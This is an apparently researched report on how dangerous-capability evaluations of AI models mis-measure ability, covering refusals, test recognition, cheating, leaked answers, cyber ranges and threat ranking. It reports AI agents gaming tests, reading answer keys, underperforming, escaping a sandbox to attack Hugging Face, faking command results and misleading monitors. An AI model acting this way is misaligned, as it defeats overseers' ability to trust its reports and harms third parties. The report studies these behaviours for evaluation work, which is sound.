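Questions with several correct options are harder to guess. With five statements, each true or false, there are 32 possible answers, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a biology test with 200 single-answer questions and 100 that can have several correct answers. Comparing scores on the two sets wouldn't isolate the effect of format unless the questions were otherwise equally hard. Giving models the same questions in both formats would be a better test and would take little extra work.

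Hacking tasks mostly avoid these problems because the model has to produce a working attack, though an AI judge may still decide whether the attack counts. In biology, multiple-choice options will usually make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. As with other easy proxies, a low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided the scorer read the answers correctly. A developer who gets a high score should repeat the questions without options before treating the score as a sign of danger.

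## Refusals, test recognition, cheating and leaked answers

A model's behaviour can distort its score even when the evaluator has chosen the scaffold, token budget and answer format well. Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, while cheating and leaked answers make it look more capable. Recognising a test could raise or lower its score. Researchers have measured how much refusals and cheating change a few scores, but most of what they know about test recognition is how often it happens.

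### Refusals

A model can refuse a task outright. It can also stop working on it without explanation, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Evaluators can't distinguish either behaviour from inability using the pass rate alone.

The most direct way to measure the effect of refusals is to compare versions of one model with and without its safeguards. The OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. On one set of free-response biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that didn't refuse scored above human experts. That version also had extra training in biology, so some of the gain was new ability. Refusals were rare on the three other biology tests,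 which cover more benign laboratory work. The error from refusals can therefore range from almost nothing to the whole score, depending on how harmful the questions look.

An evaluator without access to an unrestricted version can still estimate the error. Astra scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge questions when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as correct, so it refused 27% of the questions. It got 86% of the rest right (63 out of 73). To reach the 80% threshold, it would have needed to get only 63% of the refused questions right (17 out of 27). Astra's knowledge was therefore probably above the threshold, unless it mainly refused the hardest questions.

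OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of this error in their hacking evaluations by running models without the safeguards of the released products.

### Recognising a test

Test questions often look different from real requests. They may be oddly specific or come with an unusual number of conditions. A model that detects the difference may behave more cautiously, try less hard or look for the answer key.

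*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements of how often models recognise tests. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity, it found signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they say they do. This is plausible, but the figures come from different tests, so the gap between 9% and 26% doesn't measure how much recognition goes unmentioned.

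None of these figures show how much the score changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues define that change, the Evaluation Differential, as

ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>

where P<sub>T</sub> is the model's score when a task looks like a test and P<sub>D</sub> is its score when the same task looks like real use. An average over both conditions can't reveal the difference. A model that always succeeds in one condition and always fails in the other averages 50%, as does a model that succeeds half the time in both.

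How often a model recognises tests limits how much recognition can change its score. If it recognises 26% of the problems as tests and behaves normally on the rest, recognition can change its score by at most 26 percentage points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a change that large would require recognition to decide the result on all of those problems. The 26-point limit would be too low if the detection method missed many cases.

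Experiments have shown that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but they measured misconduct rather than ability. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers encouraged it. Anthropic reran parts of a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while stating that they were simulated. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

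An evaluator could measure the effect on a capability score by giving a model the same hacking tasks twice, once presented as a competition and once as ordinary work, and comparing the success rates. The evaluator would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a more realistic task may also prompt more refusals. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a dangerous capability.

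Researchers have also seen models reason about underperforming on purpose, but they know little about how much this lowers scores in practice.

### How much cheating adds to a hacking score

A model cheats when it takes a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. In hacking evaluations, this includes searching the web for a published solution and reading the answer from the software that runs the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of cheating's effect. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, with web access, under three prompts. One did not mention cheating, one prohibited it, and one listed forbidden actions with a warning that any of them would mean automatic failure.

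An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and people resolved the remaining disagreements. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model tried to cheat, the share that passed, and the share that passed without cheating.

| Prompt | Tried to cheat | Passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Told not to cheat | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
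| Strict warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without an instruction, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1%, about 15 points, to cheating, and say it inflated one model's score fivefold. But this assumes that models could not have honestly solved any of the tasks they passed by cheating.

Results from the other two prompts show that models could often have solved these tasks without cheating. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4, the model with the fivefold inflation, passed ten tasks, only two of them honestly. When told not to cheat, it solved nine honestly. The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.8's honest solutions from eight to 20, one more than the 19 passes it originally had when cheated ones were counted.

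A better estimate compares the original pass rate of 41.5% with the 34.4% that models achieved without cheating under the strict warning. By this measure, cheating added about 7 percentage points (rough 95% interval of 3 to 11, treating the models as independent). The estimate is too high if the warning also discouraged legitimate research, and too low if the checks missed some cheating. The effect should be smaller in an evaluation without web access or published solutions.

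Whether looking up a solution is an error depends on the claim the score is used to support. The first prompt didn't forbid it, and a real attacker can search the web for known attacks. But a score that relies on published solutions provides little evidence about whether a model can exploit flaws nobody has described, which is part of what OpenAI's Critical threshold covers.

Cheating made an even larger difference on software tasks. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when cheated attempts counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval (13 to 11,400) because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable for measuring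 horizons that long.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. An evaluator can avoid having to decide how to score cheating by removing the shortcut and rerunning the affected tasks.

### Cheating rates and changes in score

Most studies of cheating report only how often it happens. The change in score also depends on whether the cheating works and whether the model would have succeeded anyway:

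change in score = *c* × (*p*<sub>cheat</sub> − *p*<sub>honest</sub>)

Here *c* is the share of attempts that involve cheating, *p*<sub>cheat</sub> is the pass rate on those attempts, and *p*<sub>honest</sub> is the pass rate the model would have had on them without cheating. In the Cybench study without an instruction, *c* was 33% and *p*<sub>cheat</sub> was about 47%. An increase of 7 points therefore implies the models would have passed about 25% of those attempts without cheating.

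Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures *c* for 20 models on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If both models cheated at the same rates in a capability evaluation, cheating could add between 0 and 0.8 points to Astra's score and between 0 and 62.8 points to Gemini's.

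Some of the behaviour Gray Swan counts would not raise a capability score. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Such a deletion matters to anyone who wants to use the agent, but it doesn't help the agent get an answer.

Cheating rates also vary by task. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. But in AISI's hacking evaluations, Sol tried to cheat about as often as the earlier GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 12.6% for Sol, 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, each from 475 runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. AISI counted attempts, successful or not, so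 its figures don't show how much cheating would have changed the scores.

Seeing a teammate cheat successfully can make an agent much more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. Cheating rates measured on single agents may therefore underestimate cheating in evaluations with many subagents, such as OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra.

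### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained information to help them cheat.

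Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

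The attack didn't improve the models' scores. Most of the agents already had the secret string for their task through a simpler cheat, and OpenAI's scorer accepted the string without checking how they had found it. The agents continued because the public version of the benchmark also checks the method. OpenAI doesn't say how many points the simpler cheat added, so the effect of the cheating on the ExploitGym score is unknown.

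The attack added nothing to the score, but it was strong evidence of a dangerous capability, because the models found and combined unknown flaws in real systems without seeing the source code. An evaluator who simply marked these attempts as failures would have given a zero to agents that had broken into a company. CSIS describes the incident as dangerous capability appearing together with misalignment (behaviour that developers did not intend).

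Evaluators should therefore mark such an attempt as a failure on the assigned task and separately assess the skill the cheating required. Some cheating, such as reading an answer from an unprotected file, takes little skill, but breaking into Hugging Face took a great deal. The incident still doesn't show what one agent could do alone, because hundreds of agents worked together and the main model used an unusually large amount of reasoning.

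OpenAI later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt. Evaluations designed to bring out a model's full ability may therefore produce more cheating than users of the finished product would see.

### Leaked answers

A model can find leaked answers during a test or learn them in training. Claude Opus 4.6 found them during BrowseComp, a test of web research. It guessed from the style of the questions which benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key and used it. Blocking internet access can prevent this and checking the transcript can reveal it, but neither helps much against memorised answers.

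Even the honest passes in the Cybench study could reflect memorised answers. The challenges came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and solutions to many such challenges are public. A model that has memorised a solution can carry it out without searching for anything, and its transcript may look like skilled work. The honest pass rate of 34.4% may therefore still overstate how well the models would do on new challenges.

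New tasks are the best check for memorised answers, but small sets of them give imprecise results. OpenAI's check on Astra used 20 new browser flaws alongside the original 41. If a model's success rate were about 50% on both sets, the difference between its two scores would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. The new tasks might also be harder. An evaluator can check for this by running a model trained before either set was published and seeing whether its score falls by the same amount on the new tasks. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much memorised answers raise current models' scores on dangerous-capability evaluations.

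### What transcripts reveal

Log analysis means examining the record of what an agent received, did and submitted, instead of relying on its pass rate. It can show that the pass rate is too high or too low. Kirgis and colleagues used it on τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on customer-service requests, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

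Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. The two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But the search for faults began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so some of the excluded tasks may simply have been hard. The faulty tasks might also have been harder than the others even without their faults, in which case 40.0% overstates what the agents would have scored on a corrected test.

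Kirgis and colleagues cite smaller errors in other evaluations. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict scorer led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. In the Cybench study, transcripts showed that Grok 4.20 had barely tried under one of the prompts, though its pass rate alone would have suggested inability. It ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages, so Kouremetis and colleagues excluded the run.

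Automated checks can miss a lot. The AI judge in the Cybench study missed cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents. That search had left out some evaluations with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident when it checked them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

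Models can also mislead the people or programs checking them. When asked about their own cheating in AISI's tests, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. In the July incident, more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that investigators saw were easy to spot, but evaluators should still keep a record that the agent can't alter.

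Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and in failed attempts. Cheating that occurs only in failed attempts hasn't raised the score, while refusals and broken tools matter most in those attempts. An evaluator worried about overstating a capability should therefore start with the transcripts of successful attempts, and one worried about missing a capability should start with the failed ones, especially on tasks that no model has solved.

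## From test environments to real targets and later models

A model may solve a hacking task without cheating, with a good scaffold and plenty of tokens, and still fail against a real company. Whether the result carries over depends on how the real attack differs from the test in its people, targets, tools, setting and date. These differences can make the real attack easier or harder. A real attacker may have better tools than the evaluator allowed, but may also face a security team that the test left out.

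### From puzzles to networks

The simplest hacking tests are isolated puzzles, in which a model breaks into one system to find a hidden string. A cyber range requires many such steps in sequence. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles but completed a 32-step corporate attack in three of ten attempts.

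A model can do well on puzzles and still rarely finish a long attack, because small failure rates compound over many steps. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attack, a model that gets past each step 96% of the time will complete all 32 steps 27% of the time (0.96³²). At 90% per step, it will complete them only 3% of the time. Real models can often retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, so an evaluator can't calculate a range score from puzzle scores.

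AISI's ranges are also easier to attack than many real networks. AISI says they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attacks start from inside the network. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already gained access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) points out that other tests of this kind use small networks and fixed attack paths. A fixed path guarantees that a solution exists, but a real network may not have one.

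AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on Zero Energy is probably at least 74% (the lower end of a 95% interval), but this estimate does not apply to other networks.

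Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three other reasons for caution: no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The safeguards will matter less to attackers once open-weight models catch up. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal evaluations, and AISI has measured narrower gaps since. It warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

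### Adding defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker with and without AI defenders. Without defenders, it captured all six hidden strings on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30 machines. With a defender on only one machine, it still captured four of the six and between 18 and 21 of the 30. With defenders covering every machine, it captured none on either network.

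A fall from 100% to zero is larger than any scaffold effect, but the experiment probably exaggerates what a real defence would achieve. On the larger network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which would also have locked out a real company's staff and customers. The study reports only one result for each combination of network, defending model and placement, so how much luck affected the results is unknown.

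Results were mixed on two more elaborate networks. On a simulated technology company's network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. Against a defender that also used Opus 4.6, it took over only six machines in 12 hours, but it still gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts. Against a smaller defending model, it took over 11 machines in under five hours, nearly the same result as with no defender.

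On the other network, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took control of 16 machines without a defender and none with one. But the undefended attacks lasted about 48 hours over five sessions, while the attack against the Opus defender lasted seven hours. It is fairer to compare the defended attack with the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours and in which the attacker took control of only three machines.

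Most of the researchers work for security companies, one of which supplied the two elaborate networks. Even so, the results are good evidence that the effect of defenders depends on how much of the network they cover and how competent they are, so an evaluator who reports success against a "defended" network should describe the defence. The attacker was also much weaker than Astra. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would show whether newer models can get past these defences.

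### Testing on real systems

AISI has also tested models on a staging copy of its own research platform, an exercise described in its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. The most capable models combined several previously unknown flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. One model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens.

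The staging version had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. The lack of alarms in AISI's ranges may therefore matter little for claims about organisations with basic monitoring, but more for claims about those with better monitoring. AISI reports only what the systems detected, not whether staff could have stopped an attack in time.

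Realistic tools can make an evaluation dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. The new controls are sensible, but they make the tests less like real attacks, so scores may now understate what an attacker with unrestricted access could do.

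Events after a model's release are another possible check on benchmark results. Epoch AI describes sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks exaggerate the danger, because a catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one and can get around the model's safeguards.

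### Automated tests and human reviewers

Software work offers a more precise measurement of the gap between passing a test and succeeding in practice. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests, but in a real open-source project the maintainers decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They were not told who or what had written each solution.

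The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this. On average, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on 47 solutions and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The two gaps imply that the models passed the automated tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their solutions. Dividing 23% by 0.54 or 0.80 instead of 0.68 gives a gap of about 16 or 29 points. The automated tests therefore clearly overstated how often maintainers would accept the models' solutions, but the size of the overstatement is less certain than METR's standard error implies.

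The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Better prompts might remove many of the problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that projects write their tests to check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works. METR found this on only one of the 27 tasks where maintainers looked at rejected solutions, which is too few to show how common it is.

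The 24-point gap is probably too large to apply to hacking, because maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, which doesn't matter to an attacker if the attack works. Rejections of code that failed to solve the problem or broke something else are more relevant. Severity is harder for a program to score. In AISI's cloud exercise, models that only read the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit.

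### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers study a few long, realistic tasks closely instead of scoring hundreds of short ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation. The task usually runs outside a sandbox and would take a person days or weeks. People may help the model with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers rely mainly on log analysis.

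Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The attempt cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

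An ordinary benchmark might have counted the agent as failing when it reached a security check that Apple requires a person to complete. An open-world evaluation avoids that error and can give early warning of a new ability, so it suits a threshold that depends on whether a model can do something at all. OpenAI's expert-led test of Astra on a real browser took a similar approach.

Results from open-world tasks are hard to reproduce or compare. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Another model might do better or worse by luck, and the internet changes between tests. Human help can also make an agent look more independent than it is, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention. Failures are especially hard to interpret, because a second attempt might have succeeded. Evaluators can use a few open-world tasks to find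 out what is possible, but they need repeated tests to estimate how often a model succeeds or how much a scaffold affects its success.

### Outdated models

A result can also become misleading when better models appear after the test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Its September 2026 version compares the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Starace cites a gap of 10.85 points, from an earlier version. At 14 points a year, either gap is about nine months of progress.

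Few papers give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of them. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. If the estimated dates are too late, they make the models look more outdated than they were. But researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use recent models, so three months could be too low for the typical paper. The overall gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

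Slower kinds of research report on older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. These figures measure a model's age when the study appeared, not its distance behind the frontier. Even so, anyone who wants evidence about current models faces a trade-off between rigour and recency. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, tested models from mid-2025.

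Developers usually test their own newest models, so they avoid much of this delay. But even a new version of the same model can change the result. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, though that increase could easily be luck. The later version also completed AISI's industrial range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

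Forecasts based on old results can go wrong quickly too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its hacking tasks doubled every eight months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

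### Whether an effect lasts

Designers who use published effect sizes to decide which threats matter assume the effects will be similar for the next model. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Prompt wording seems to matter less for recent models, larger token budgets often help newer ones more, and scaffold effects show no clear trend. It is unclear from METR's data whether the gap between automated tests and maintainers is changing. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but by only 4.1 (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when released.

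Rankings may hold up better than effect sizes. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, predictions of exact scores got worse, but the order stayed stable. A stable order helps with choosing between models, but not with deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The spread between models shows how uncertain a prediction for the next one should be. If researchers have measured an effect on *k* models, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a 95% prediction interval for another model is

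*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *t* is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer models (2.57 for six). On FrontierMath, the larger token budget raised scores by an average of 11.7 points across six models. If the ±11.0 reported with that figure is the standard deviation between models, the interval for the average gain runs from about 0 to 23 points, but the next model could gain as much as 42. The formula gives a lower limit of −19, which is implausible because extra tokens should rarely lower a score. It also assumes that the next model resembles the first six, which is doubtful when models are improving quickly.

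Combining effects from different generations is riskier still. For example, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the estimated losses from using an older model, a weaker scaffold, fewer tools and other limitations, and get a system with about 12% of the frontier's performance. They acknowledge that the losses are not independent and that four of the estimates also include a change of model. The calculation therefore counts some progress between models as an effect of scaffolds or tools, so 12% is a poor estimate of the effect of weak elicitation alone.

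The safest approach is to repeat a small matched comparison on each new model. In the earlier example with 40 hacking tasks, the standard error of a scaffold's effect was 4.7 points. One such comparison on each of the old and new models could show that a 20-point effect had disappeared, but not that a 5-point effect had doubled.

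## Ranking the threats by their effect on the decision

A threat to validity matters to a developer only if dealing with it could change the developer's decision. A large error in a score far from the capability threshold can therefore matter less than a small error in a score near it. Designers should rank threats by their chance of changing the decision rather than by size alone, and should also consider how much harm the wrong decision would do and how much effort it would take to deal with each threat.

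### The ranking rule

The rule uses five numbers:

- *b* is the expected shift, the number of points the score would probably rise if the evaluator removed the threat. It is positive if the evaluation understates the ability and negative if it overstates it.
- *s* is the uncertainty in that shift, as a standard deviation.
- *m* is the threshold minus the score. It is positive when the score is below the threshold, and it is the same for every threat.
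- *H* is the harm of the wrong decision.
- *C* is the cost of controlling the threat.

If the shift follows a normal distribution, the chance that correcting an underestimate lifts the score over the threshold is

Φ((*b* − *m*)/*s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. When the score is already above the threshold, the chance that a correction brings it below is Φ((*m* − *b*)/*s*). Multiplying the chance by *H* and dividing by *C* gives the expected harm avoided per dollar.

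The uncertainty *s* has to cover differences between models as well as noise, unless the evaluator has measured the effect on the model being evaluated. For the larger token budget that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath, *b* is 11.7 points and *s* is about 12 for a new model. If that model scored 10 points below a threshold, the larger budget would have a 56% chance of lifting it over. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the average gain was 0.3 points, the chance would be practically zero. The token budget's rank therefore depends on the evaluation.

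### A worked example

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model's true success rate is at least 60%. All the numbers here are invented. Missing a dangerous capability would cause $1 billion of expected harm, and adding safeguards needlessly would cost $50 million. Separate tests of a larger token budget, a better scaffold and another answer format cost $10,000 each. Measuring the effect of the missing part of the construct requires a $2 million laboratory trial.

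| Threat | *b* | *s* | Score 48%: chance of crossing | Harm avoided per dollar | Score 72%: chance of falling below | Harm avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | +20 | 8 | 84% | $84,000 | 0% | $0.16 |
| Scaffold | +10 | 10 | 42% | $42,000 | 1% | $70 |
| Answer format | 0 | 5 | 1% | $820 | 1% | $41 |
| Missing construct | −20 | 15 | 2% | $8 | 70% | $18 |

At a score of 48%, the token budget is the most important threat because its expected shift is larger than the 12-point gap to the threshold. The missing construct has an equally large expected shift but ranks last, because correcting it would probably move the score further from the threshold. At 72%, the missing construct ranks first and the token budget ranks last, since more tokens would only raise a score that is already over the threshold. The expected shifts are the same in both cases, so a designer needs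 at least a rough score before ranking the threats.

At 72%, the scaffold and format checks avoid more harm per dollar than the trial because they are 200 times cheaper, although each has only about a 1% chance of changing the decision. The developer should run them first but should still run the trial afterward, because it would avoid about $35 million of expected harm, compared with only about $1 million for the three cheap checks together.

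These figures assume that the developer would otherwise accept the raw score as accurate. A developer who already suspects that the score is too low can add safeguards without running the experiment. At these costs, adding safeguards is the better choice whenever the chance of a true rate above 60% exceeds about 5%. If the score is 48% and the token budget is the only concern, adding safeguards immediately carries a 16% chance of wasting $50 million, an expected loss of $8 million. Testing with the larger budget can therefore save at most $8 million. If the scaffold is the only concern, the chance of waste is 58%, so the scaffold experiment is worth up to $29 million.

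This is the logic of value-of-information analysis, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains for public health. A study is worth running if the expected benefit of a better decision exceeds the study's cost. The threat with the highest chance of crossing would be the most dangerous to ignore, but an experiment is often worth most when its outcome is uncertain.

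### Threshold analysis in medicine

Medical researchers already ask how large a bias would have to be to change a decision. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) applied this question to studies that compare many treatments at once. In one such study, of weight-loss diets, low-fat diets ranked first and low-carbohydrate diets a close second. For six of the ten comparisons between diets, a bias of 5 kg in either direction would not have changed the recommendation. For three others, a bias of about 1 kg would have switched it to low-carbohydrate diets.

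Quality ratings did not predict which comparisons mattered to the recommendation. Reviewers had rated the evidence for one comparison "low", but it would have taken an implausible bias of 4.5 kg to change the recommendation. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, also note that rating a study's risk of bias does not show how the bias would affect the decision. The same is true of the ratings that Uuk and colleagues gave to studies of loss of control, because a study can deserve a poor rating for a flaw that could never change what a developer does.

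A simple version of the method needs no estimates of harm or cost. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* describes an interval within which a shift leaves the decision unchanged. In the worked example, a score of 48% stays below the threshold for any shift smaller than +12. The 95% range for the answer format is about −10 to +10, and the range for the missing construct goes up to about +9, so the designer can set both aside. The range extends to about +36 for the token budget and about +30 for the scaffold, so those threats need attention.

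To estimate *b* and *s* when a study has several flaws, a designer can use the method in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009). The first step is to describe an ideal version of each study. Differences between the actual and the ideal study are internal biases, and differences between the ideal study and the question at hand are external biases. Each bias gets a mean and a variance, and if the biases are independent, the means and the variances can each be summed. When Turner's team applied this method to studies of a preventive treatment in pregnancy, the estimated benefit grew by about 10%, while its variance almost tripled.

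Turner and colleagues also separate biases that add a fixed amount from biases that grow with the effect. An uplift trial can have the second kind. If a fifth of the no-AI group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, the measured benefit shrinks by a fifth, which is 1 point if the true benefit is 5 points and 8 points if it is 40. A designer should therefore calculate *b* for the result in question rather than reuse a number of points from another study.

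### The measured effects side by side

The table lists the main measurements of each threat, in percentage points unless otherwise noted. "Too low" means the threat makes a model look less capable than it is. Evidence is "good" if a matched comparison gives a usefully narrow estimate, "fair" if something else may explain part of the effect, and "weak" if the true effect could easily be very different from the measured one.

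| Threat | Source and domain | Error in the score | Size | Quality of evidence | Relevance to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory work | Zhang, Knight and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues; biology | Too high | Benefit of AI overstated 2.5 times (1.2–5.3) | Weak: people, duration and tools also differed | Direct |
| No defenders | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues; hacking | Too high | Attacker's success falls from 100% to 0–55% | Weak: one result per setting | Direct |
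| Small token budget | Kassianik and colleagues; hacking | Too low | 2.6 to 18.8 | Good, for one range of budgets | Direct |
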